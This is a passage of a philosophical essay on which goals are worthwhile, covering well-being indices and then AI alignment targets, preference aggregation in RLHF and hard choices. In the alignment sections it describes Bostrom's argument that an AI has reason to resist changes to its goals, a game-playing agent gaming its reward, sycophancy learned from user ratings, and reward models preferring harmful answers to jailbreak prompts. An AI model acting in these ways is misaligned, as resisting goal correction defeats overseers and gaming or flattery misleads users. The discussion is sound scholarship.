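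Thresholds avoid the need to choose weights, but somebody still has to set them, and X would also pass if the threshold were 40. A poor government that cannot meet all ten also needs to know what to do first. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic because any choice wrongs some citizens, and says governments should work towards a future in which nobody faces them. That is a good long-term aim, but it does not help a government choose between funding clinics and schools this year.

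Nussbaum drew up the list herself and revised it after discussions with others, including women in India. She defends each item by asking whether a life without it would be worthy of human dignity. She hopes people with different religions and philosophies can accept the list for political purposes.

Sen accepts lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, and he helped Haq make one. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he objects to a single fixed list that theorists choose without public discussion. He thinks priorities depend on circumstances. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic schooling and health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made that capability much more important.

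In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), Nussbaum argues that praising freedom in general is not enough, because some freedoms are trivial and others are harmful. Her examples include motorcyclists' freedom to ride without helmets and industry's freedom to pollute. Anyone assessing a society has to leave such freedoms out, and so needs some view about which capabilities should count.

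She is right about that, but an assessor can use a list this year without claiming it is final, and Nussbaum describes hers as open to revision. Nussbaum and Sen differ most over a society that debates the matter and leaves out something important, such as schooling for girls. Nussbaum can use her list to condemn the omission. Sen can object that the debate wasn't open if women had no part in it. His objection would be weaker if women took part and agreed, perhaps because they had grown up expecting nothing else.

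### Gross National Happiness

Bhutan's government has adopted a much longer list than the Human Development Index's. Its fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, promoted Gross National Happiness in the 1970s, and the 2008 constitution made it a policy goal. According to Zee News' *Bhutan*, the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies developed the index that measures it. Știrile ProTV's *Țara care folosește indicatorul de Fericire Națională Brută*, a Romanian news report, describes the results of the latest national survey, from 2022.

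The index has 33 indicators in nine domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, culture, good governance, community vitality, ecology and living standards. The domains have equal weight, so living standards and culture each count for one ninth of the total. Within the domains, objective indicators have larger weights than self-reported ones.

The Human Development Index combines national averages, but Bhutan's index starts with individuals. For each indicator, the researchers check whether a person has enough of it. Someone who has enough in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators counts as happy. The index is then:

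*GNH = share who are happy + (share who are not × the average proportion of indicators in which they have enough)*

In 2022, 48.1 per cent of people counted as happy, up from 40.9 per cent in 2010. Most of the rest were "moderately happy", and 6.4 per cent of the population were "unhappy". The index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. The 2022 figures imply that people not counted as happy had enough in about 58 per cent of the weighted indicators on average.

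An index that assesses each person first can show whether the same people lack several things at once. Suppose a village has three people, and the index has three equally weighted domains. If each person lacks a different one, all three have enough in two thirds of the domains and count as happy, so the village scores 1. If one person lacks all three and the others lack nothing, the village scores 0.67. In both cases two thirds of the villagers have enough in each domain, so an index built from domain averages would give the same score.

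But six of the nine domains are just enough to reach the 66 per cent line, so somebody could be in poor health, have no schooling, live in poverty and still count as happy. Nussbaum would not let good governance and community life make up for these deprivations.

The equal weights in Bhutan's index are as arbitrary as those in the Human Development Index, and its choice of domains is more controversial. The culture domain covers language, traditions and the arts, and psychological well-being includes spirituality. A state that measures its success partly by how well people keep up traditions has taken a position on which ways of life are worthwhile. The index also surveys only people who live in Bhutan now, so it leaves out the roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people who fled or were expelled from the south in the early 1990s, after the government had imposed northern dress and restricted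 the teaching of Nepali.

The method can be used with domains other than Bhutan's. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the technique of counting each person's shortfalls. In *Beyond GDP*, Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) propose that other countries develop a Multidimensional Well-being Index for their own circumstances, with a globally comparable version to follow.

### What the United Nations has settled so far

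Member states of the United Nations agreed in 2024 to look for a limited set of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP). The Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group in May 2025. The economists Nora Lustig and Kaushik Basu co-chaired it, and most of the other members were economists, statisticians or officials.

In its report of May 2026, the Group proposed 31 indicators in four parts. Five concern peace, human rights and respect for the planet. Fourteen cover current well-being, including household income, life satisfaction, loneliness and clean drinking water. Six measure inequality and exclusion, and the last six measure what a country is leaving for its future, such as natural resources and trust between people.

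The members preferred indicators that are useful for policy, easy to understand, and backed by agreed statistical methods and regular figures from most of the world. Almost half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments had already accepted. Many of the people they consulted warned against politically sensitive measures. These are reasonable ways to choose statistics that governments will publish, but they favour purposes that are easy to measure and hard to object to.

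As a result, nothing on the dashboard measures play, the arts or the advance of knowledge, although play is on Nussbaum's list and culture is one of Bhutan's domains. The Group left out research and innovation because it regards them as means to well-being. A country could close its observatories and orchestras and keep the same 31 scores, unless the closures affected something like employment or life satisfaction. The indicators mostly describe conditions that people need for almost any goal, so they are less useful for judging whether a society has chosen worthwhile ones.

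The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP admits that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator rises and another falls. It recommends developing a few headline numbers to publish alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on any. The report describes two possibilities. One adjusts household income per person up or down according to how the country's inequality compares with a fixed reference level. The other also adjusts income for inequality, then reduces the result if health, the environment or some other dimension falls short of a benchmark.

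The larger index needs weights, and the Group considers several ways to find them. Statisticians can derive weights from patterns in the data, but two indicators may rise and fall together without either being important. Experts or the public can deliberate about weights, but the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers put the question. Researchers can also infer weights from people's preferences, for instance from how strongly each dimension is associated with life satisfaction. This method has the weakness of any subjectivist criterion of worth. If people had grown used to having no schools, learning might get a very low weight.

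Small differences in weights can change a ranking. In *Progressing Beyond GDP*, Samans (2026) proposes a headline measure that combines GDP per person with a score for median living standards, and he accepts either equal weights or weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In the earlier example with the 18-year limit, moving from equal weights to 0.4 for the first dimension and 0.6 for the second puts Y ahead of X.

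The choice of dimensions can reverse real comparisons too. In *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, Brosio and Giovannini (2026) compare the European Union with the United States between 2010 and 2023. GDP per person grew by 17 per cent in the EU and 25 per cent in the US, but on a wellbeing index from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the EU gained 9.5 points and the US 1.2. One of the two co-wrote the study behind the index, and Giovannini was a member of the Expert Group, so they are not neutral about which measure is right. The reversal still shows that whether Europe is falling behind depends on the measure chosen.

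Governments are now discussing the Group's proposals. United Nations (2026) updates describe an "elements paper" from September, which drew on more than 160 submissions. The emerging approach keeps GDP, adds a limited set of internationally comparable indicators, and lets each country adapt the set. Governments disagree about whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. Bizikova and Adhikari report a similar split among commentators. Some think only another single number can compete with GDP, while others fear that one would hide the poverty and inequality that the new measures are supposed to reveal.

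In November 2026, Spain and Malaysia, which now lead the talks, released a roadmap towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Delegates who can't agree on a single overall number could use Sen's method and publish only the comparisons that hold for every set of weights that a government is willing to defend. Many pairs of countries would remain unranked, but a government whose country ranked below another under all those weights could not attribute the result to the formula.

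## What an AI system's objective should be taken from

Governments that disagree about how to measure progress can publish several measures and keep debating, but the people who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to train it towards something before the debate is settled. *AI alignment* is the work of making such a system pursue the aims its designers or society intend. The technical part of this work is finding reliable ways to give a machine an aim. The other part is deciding which aim to give it, which again raises the question of which goals are worthwhile.

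### Why a clever machine might not choose well

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out for itself what is worth pursuing. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions on the two perpendicular axes of a graph.

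Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would make the second AI better at producing paperclips. It might design faster factories and melt down cars and hospital beds for wire, without malice towards the people who needed them.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Sparta's generals had plenty of this skill. The main objection to his thesis is that a fully rational agent would also see that making paperclips is not worth losing a hospital, and that seeing this would move it to stop.

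Bostrom gives several reasons why a very intelligent machine might still pursue a goal like making paperclips. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, so a machine could believe that hospitals matter more and still make paperclips. If Hume was wrong, the machine's desire for paperclips might be strong enough to override its beliefs, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming beliefs of the kind that motivate. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. Bostrom also uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning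 how to satisfy it.

The reply depends partly on a narrow definition of intelligence, and the objector may reserve the word "rational" for agents who also choose good ends. That doesn't help anyone building a machine, since a powerful system that falls short of the objector's standard will still make paperclips. The thesis is only about which agents are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Neither argument shows which goals real systems are likely to have. The thesis also doesn't imply that nothing is objectively worthwhile, so Wolf could accept it and still hold that the paperclip machine is making a mistake.

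A machine trained on human writing may describe very well what people find worthwhile without pursuing it. If it has a bad goal, it may not abandon that goal over time. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it usually has a reason to prevent changes to the goal. There are exceptions, such as an agent that already has the goal of becoming more compassionate.

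Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article, argues that designers can't just tell a machine to do what is right, because they have to give it a question it can compute, and the word "right" isn't one. If the designers are sure that a paperclip machine is not working out what is right, they must already have some idea of what rightness involves, and they need to put that idea into the machine.

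### Six possible targets

The philosopher Margit Sutrop warns that "value" has become a placeholder in this field. *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* (Sutrop, 2020) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's (2020) list of six things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Aligning with one rather than another can give very different results. Suppose Nora, a retired teacher, tells an AI assistant, "Help me live as healthily as I can."

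An assistant that followed Nora's *instructions* literally might tell her to sell her bicycle because she could fall off it, and to avoid her grandchildren because they have colds. She asked for only one of the things she cares about, so a literal assistant would sacrifice the others to it. Gabriel compares this literalism to the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. He also mentions a program that researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

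Nora's *intention* is more sensible. She would like more energy and fewer doctor's appointments, and she assumes her grandchildren will keep visiting. An assistant that understood this would be very useful. Gabriel notes, however, that intentions can be misinformed or harmful. They can also be trivial. If Nora sincerely intended to spend every waking hour on her health, an assistant that served her intentions would help her do it. It would be applying the simplest subjectivist criterion, on which a goal is worthwhile because someone has it.

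*Revealed preferences* are the preferences a person's behaviour shows, but many different aims could explain the same behaviour. Nora buys pastries most mornings and watches videos until one o'clock. An assistant might conclude that she wants pastries and videos and find her better ones, but she may go to the bakery for the conversation. People also choose things out of addiction, and people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. If doctors have told Nora for years that exhaustion is normal at her age, she may have stopped looking for a remedy.

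The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which they would learn mainly from what people do. In earlier interviews he spoke of human values, but he dropped the word to avoid suggesting that he was installing one ideal moral system. Sutrop objects that preferences can be immoral. A customer might prefer a self-driving car that ignores traffic lights to get him home sooner, and a machine that only satisfied preferences would have no reason to refuse.

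An assistant could instead follow Nora's *informed preferences*, what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. This would correct her mistakes about sleep and pastry. But a perfectly informed Nora might decide to spend her retirement lowering her cholesterol by another fraction of a per cent, just as the informed grass-counter would go on counting. Some philosophers define rationality to include choosing valid ends, which would rule out both projects. The assistant would then need a criterion of worth before it could work out what a rational Nora would want.

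An assistant that served Nora's *interests* would aim at what is objectively best for her. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely about the core of well-being, which includes health, security, relationships and autonomy. Such an assistant could warn Nora that she is losing friends over her cholesterol project. But it couldn't work out from a list of goods whether an hour's sleep would be better for her than a late evening with her sister. It would also confuse what is worthwhile with what is good for her, so it might try to talk her out of sitting up for weeks with a dying friend.

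Gabriel's last candidate is *values*, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. An assistant with this objective can consider the dying friend, animals and future generations. But a society's definition can be wrong. For example, an assistant that shared Sparta's values would have advised a homesick seven-year-old to toughen up.

Gabriel accepts that in practice a machine can align only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. He prefers to base alignment on principles, and thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to discover the true moral theory. This is a good answer to the complaint that engineers are imposing their own values, but it doesn't settle which goals are worthwhile, because people could agree on fair principles and use them to choose trivial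 goals.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a more ambitious version of informed preference, for everyone at once. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

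One proposal is that a superintelligent machine should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. To *extrapolate* a wish is to predict how it would change under these conditions. The machine would need a detailed model of people's minds to make this prediction.

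The conditions correct more than factual errors. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If he became the person he wishes to be, he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. The machine must also predict how people would influence one another, because nobody forms their wishes alone.

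Yudkowsky measures how far to trust an extrapolation in three ways:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

He thinks an everyday assistant should stay close to what its user actually wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the assistant should accept his decision. Nora's assistant could therefore point out that a supplement she asked for doesn't work and suggest another, but it shouldn't overrule her because of what a wiser Nora might say.

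### When the wishes do not converge

Extrapolated wishes may still conflict. Yudkowsky counts them as coherent when many people strongly agree and few strongly object, and a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might fail against a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He also thinks the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

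The machine should leave a matter for people to decide where there is no coherence. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be made into paperclips, and the machine should act on that, but people would still want different pizza toppings, and it should leave that choice to them. If it found no coherence anywhere, even about the paperclips, its designers should suspect a fault in their method of extrapolation. Yudkowsky wants a young system to stop and call a programmer, rather than guess, if it meets too much chaos.

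This is a sensible policy for a powerful machine, but it leaves most questions about a society's purposes unanswered. Joan might still prefer the cathedral, and Martin the Mars mission, even if they knew everything and thought for a thousand years. The machine would then protect them both from disaster and return the decision to parliament. A pluralist will see nothing wrong with that if the projects are on a par. But if one is more worthwhile, the policy gives the machine no basis for recommending it.

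Convergence doesn't prove that a goal is worthwhile, either. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolation is supposed to prevent this by having the machine follow what they would want if they knew more facts, had heard more arguments and understood themselves better. That might not be enough for the Spartans. They would learn that their empire fell, but becoming more the people they wished to be might make them braver and even less interested in music. Yudkowsky's proposal lets people's own ideals guide the extrapolation, so bad ideals can survive it.

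Coherent extrapolated volition supplies a criterion of worth if a goal is worthwhile because idealised people would agree in wanting it. This criterion is a form of subjectivism that requires a great deal of calculation, and it faces the dilemma of the ideal judge. Nobody can apply it by hand to a doubtful case, and according to the article, even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden. The article also advises against using the proposal for a first attempt at advanced AI.

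### Aspirations above a floor

Perhaps designers don't have to extrapolate anyone's values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should align with what people aspire to rather than what they reward in practice. For example, people say they want honest advice, but they give higher ratings to AI answers that agree with them. Training on such ratings produces *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

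Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor with four parts. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how the system may pursue it, and the system may not trade them off. For example, an assistant might get Nora to exercise more by telling her that a daily walk will add ten years to her life when the evidence supports only two. The floor forbids this lie even if it would be good for her. The assistant may still choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does.

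Above the floor, the system should adapt to its users. It can change its language and manners, and give different advice to people who rank family and independence differently. It should not adapt to values that violate the floor. Suppose Nora lives where patients bribe a clerk to see a specialist sooner. An assistant that had learned local preferences might tell her how much to pay, while one that respected the floor would refuse. Kazeev and Phan think refusing matters because corrupt customs and corrupt institutions sustain each other, and an AI that gave fluent advice on bribery would strengthen both.

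An obvious objection is that the floor is a product of one culture, the modern West. The floor's proponents accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by whether statements match what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. They add that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed, and describe the result as "an objectivity of means, not of ends".

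That description is accurate, so the floor contains no criterion of worth. Accurate numbers would help even someone whose goal was to count sand. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as a good outcome, and treat a contested choice of goal as a legitimate difference of values. An education adviser could judge its success by pupils' earnings, their autonomy or the harmony of their society, and the floor provides no basis for choosing among these. Nora's assistant could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful while helping her give up everything else for the sake of her cholesterol.

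The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan want it to. They report that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. They don't want an AI to endorse the practice. An accurate assistant would have to report the evidence that physical punishment harms children, but a parent can accept that evidence and still care more about obedience. Where the practice is legal, the four parts of the floor do not obviously forbid advice on how to do it. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, but somebody would still have to decide which answers are harmful.

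### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the problem starts earlier, with how engineers represent what people care about. A preference ranking records that someone chose A over B, but not whether she did so out of conviction, habit, addiction or fear of what the neighbours would think. A social media company can therefore start with a user's wish for friendship, measure it as time spent on the site, and report it to investors as revenue.

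Written principles have a different weakness, which is that their wording can leave open what the AI should do. If a company tells its AI to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "helpful" could mean handing them over, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it fits with other things that matter to her. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without choosing what anybody says. They describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value:

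1. It must have the right subject or form. For example, it must be part of living well and not only a means to something else.
2. It must be connected with real practices or with moral situations that people have struggled with.
3. It must show a basic kind of fitness, as honesty does by being useful to many people in many circumstances.
4. It must improve on an earlier value, for instance by correcting an omission, or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should come first.

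Respect for the person one is talking to might improve on both honesty and tact in this last way, because it helps explain when to be blunt. The paper's discussion of health is close to Nora's case. When a user says she is interested in healthy living, the assistant should ask what she values about health before it optimises anything. Nora might answer that she misses swimming with her friends. That would give the assistant a much better aim than improving her cholesterol level.

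Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author, helped to develop an interview method based on this idea. AI language models interview people about how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When they reflected on what they would consider in choosing a reply, they mentioned whether she could talk to mentors she trusted and whether the decision connected with her own faith and conscience. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

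This shows that careful questions can elicit more than slogans, which is an improvement on counting clicks. It is weaker evidence that the winning values are wiser, since people can think a process fair and its result mistaken. The participants also judge which values are wiser, so the method relies on them to be competent judges, as Mill relied on people who had tried both pleasures.

The filters mostly separate final goals from instrumental ones, not worthwhile goals from trivial ones. Edelman and colleagues would exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because it is merely a means. That is true for most people, but a miser wants money for its own sake. Excluding his goal too would require judging that hoarding is no part of living well, which is a judgement of worth. If his goal passes the filter, so does that of a grass-counter who loves exactness. Requiring a value to improve on an earlier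 one doesn't remove the difficulty when the person or the community decides what counts as an improvement, since a Spartan could go on improving his courage forever.

The researchers do not claim to have a complete theory of value. They say that they want to leave people free to decide which values to endorse, and that thick models are still mostly theoretical. An assistant built on their ideas would be better at finding out what Nora cares about, but she would still have to judge whether she cares about the right things.

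### Starting from what people want to avoid

Sutrop doubts that people will ever agree on what they really want, because they have different values and ends. She thinks they may agree on what they do not want, and that alignment should begin there. She defends pluralism and, like Berlin, denies that it leads to relativism. A moral problem may have no single best answer, but some answers, such as slavery, can still be clearly wrong.

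She explains how this is possible with a distinction from John Kekes. *Primary values* are the same for everyone because they come from needs all humans share, such as food, intimacy and social order. *Secondary values* depend on a tradition or a person's circumstances. Everyone needs intimacy, for example, but its form varies between societies. A machine could protect primary values everywhere without deciding which secondary values are best.

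Yudkowsky's machine has a similar bias, since it needs less agreement to prevent something than to promote it. This makes sense because the same disaster can ruin people with very different aims. Human extinction, for example, would prevent both the building of a cathedral and a mission to Mars. A designer who is unsure what is worthwhile can still try to keep the alternatives open.

But people agree less than Sutrop suggests. She includes sexism and female circumcision among the things we must be able to call unacceptable, and both still have many defenders. The figures on hitting children show that many people don't regard a common harm as a harm. She could reply that they lack empathy or haven't imagined what it is like for the child. That may be true, but her argument would then rely on a view about who judges well rather than on what people already agree about.

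Avoiding harm also can't be a machine's whole objective, because Nora's assistant could then succeed by never answering her. It needs some positive aim, and if it takes that aim from Nora, it will help her with anything harmless. Trivial goals are often harmless. If everyone had enough to eat, a country could devote its best engineers and most powerful computers to a complete catalogue of beer mats without violating anybody's primary values.

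## Designing AI systems for people whose values differ

Nora's assistant can take its goal from Nora, but a company's AI system may serve millions of people who want different things. Its developers have to decide how to count those people's judgements, and they often do so unknowingly by choosing a training method.

### From many comparisons to one score

Language models like the one behind ChatGPT learn partly from people's comparisons. A company shows somebody two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It uses many of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a function that gives any answer a single score, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

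Most developers find the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on *d*, which is A's score minus B's:

*chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))*

The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded comparisons.

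This works well when people agree about what makes an answer good and only sometimes make mistakes. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A and the other 27 misread the question, a one-point lead is a fair summary. But the 27 may have understood the question and want something else. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats such disagreement as noise around a shared standard.

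Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people really disagree, this kind of training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that awards points by position. With three options, a voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none.

Suppose a town asks how it should spend a bequest, and 100 users compare three answers. Answer A recommends an observatory. Answers B and C both recommend a concert hall, but C is badly written. Sixty users rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

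| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (observatory) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B (concert hall) | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C (concert hall, badly written) | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins by 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 users prefer A to B. If the developers leave out C, A wins by 60 to 40. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same proportions, in which red comes out as a group's favourite colour although three of its five members rank blue first.

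Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these comparisons, with C's score set to 0, gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. Under these scores, 58 per cent of users would prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. The best fit on a single scale puts B above A because everyone prefers B to C, while only 60 users prefer A to C.

So an answer that nobody ranks first determines which of the other two wins, and this breaks the third of Arrow's conditions. This could easily happen because language models produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. To use it, developers need a way to measure similarity, and they may disagree about whether a concert hall and an opera house are nearly the same recommendation.

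B may still be the better choice for the town, because nobody ranks it last, while forty users rank the observatory last. Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone can accept, which is a reasonable aim for a building that everyone will pay for. The method is less attractive for advice on how to live, where it could favour bland answers over ones that some people find valuable and others dislike.

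Developers can also switch to a different voting rule without meaning to. Before training, many replace the comparisons of each pair with the majority's verdict, so that the data record only that A beat B. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on these verdicts ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the recommendation changes to A, the observatory.

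People who know the rule can also manipulate it. If the 60 supporters of the observatory falsely claim to prefer C to B, A still has 120 points, C rises to 100, and B falls to 80, so A wins.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model must also score answers nobody has compared, so its ranking may differ from Borda count, sometimes for the worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some simple reward models can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers it.

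### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students with low incomes. For them the information is a small nuisance, but a poorer student may need it to afford college. Training on the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

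Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer does the most good on average. Giving more weight to strong preferences is risky because it would give fanatics more influence.

Some researchers propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on pairs of answers, half of which people had judged by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. On prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 per cent of cases. One of the new models did so in 32 per cent of cases when it used the average of each range, but in 13 per cent when it used the bottom. Using the bottom of the range, it was also almost as good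 as the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions.

Developers can therefore use a range to identify controversial answers. They still have to decide what to do about them, and judging every answer by its harshest critics would rule out a lot of good advice.

Another approach, the *maximal lottery*, doesn't use scores. It picks an answer at random, with the odds set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat it by majority on average. If one answer beats every other by majority, as A does, the lottery always picks it. But majorities can form a cycle. If a third of users rank the answers X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The lottery then picks each answer a third of the time. This is a fair way to handle a cycle, but it does nothing for the 40 users who wanted a concert hall, because the same majority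 is against them every time.

### Hard choices

These methods deal with disagreement between people. But one person can also find two options on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A single score can't represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If a machine gave both the cathedral and the Mars mission a score of 7, one extra stained-glass window would be enough to put the cathedral ahead, even if the person still found them on a par.

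Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the usual alternatives to a single score don't help, whether the options are incomparable or on a par.

The software in a self-driving car typically scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then chooses the one with the best weighted total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible moral judgement.

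The main alternative is to list every option that no other option dominates, a set engineers call the *Pareto front*. Researchers did this for the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance, wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, discarded the dominated ones, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

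Such a list is useful, but it doesn't show which choices are hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because the cake is better in one respect. The list may also include options a person considers exactly equal.

Wang suggests giving a machine several reward models, each with a different but reasonable set of weights. If the same option scores highest in all of them, the machine prefers it. If the models conflict, the choice is hard. In the earlier example, society Y scores higher than X when health has a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, but X scores higher when the weight is 0.6, so the machine would report a hard choice. It would still do so if X's health score rose by one point. But it would rank both societies above Z.

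This applies Sen's intersection approach to an AI system, and again somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable. The meaning of a conflict also depends on why the designers included each set of weights. A conflict suggests parity if they think each set is a legitimate way to balance the values, but it reflects only their uncertainty if they think one set is correct and don't know which.

Wang does not think the argument applies directly to language models, because Wang sees them as only playing the part of someone making a choice. They can write that a choice is hard, but Wang doubts that they could learn to recognise hard choices reliably from data about what people choose. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over.

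Developers could also ask her whether a slightly cheaper flight to Barcelona would have changed her mind. If not, she probably didn't regard the cities as equal. But someone who was merely unsure might give the same answer, so Wang's doubt remains. An adviser can still be useful without resolving that doubt. It could tell parliament that a small improvement to the cathedral shouldn't decide the matter but a cure for malaria should.

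The legal scholar Allan McCay raises a similar worry about law, where judges weigh values as different as justice and efficiency. In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, he argues that AI may be slow to take over such work. He adds that a system which excelled at other tasks but couldn't rationally resolve conflicts between such values would be "super-ish", not truly superintelligent. In *An incommensurability benchmark*, he notes that the same difficulty may arise when AI systems judge which research problems matter.

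McCay's standard may be too demanding. If two options are on a par, even the most intelligent system could not find a better one, and a system that reported this would be correct. His other suggestion, that developers should test whether a system recognises such choices, is more useful.

People can sometimes settle a hard choice by changing what they care about. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. If the student decides to fight after long thought, he also makes himself into a certain kind of person, which he would not do by tossing a coin. Current AI systems can't revise their own objectives in this way, and Wang warns that it might be dangerous to let them. A parliament choosing a national purpose has time to deliberate, so its AI adviser can leave the decision to its members. A self-driving car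 in traffic can't wait for people to deliberate, so its engineers should admit that the weights they gave it determine the choice.

### The specification trap

A *specification* is a statement of what an AI system should value, such as a reward model or a set of written principles. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a fixed specification can't keep a powerful, autonomous system aligned. The argument, which first appeared in December 2025, runs roughly as follows:

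1. Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose.
2. Human values are plural and often incommensurable, so no consistent scale can represent them completely.
3. A powerful AI system changes the world it works in, so any fixed statement of values will stop fitting that world.
4. The known remedy for each of these problems relies on something that another of them rules out.
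5. Therefore a fixed specification is not enough.

The first premise comes from David Hume and is hard to dispute, especially since a record of people's choices doesn't even show their reasons. Designers can add a moral assumption, for instance that a system should respect what people decide by a fair procedure. Spizzirri replies that they then need to justify it. That is true, but people who draft laws also need to justify their moral assumptions, and we don't conclude from this that laws are useless.

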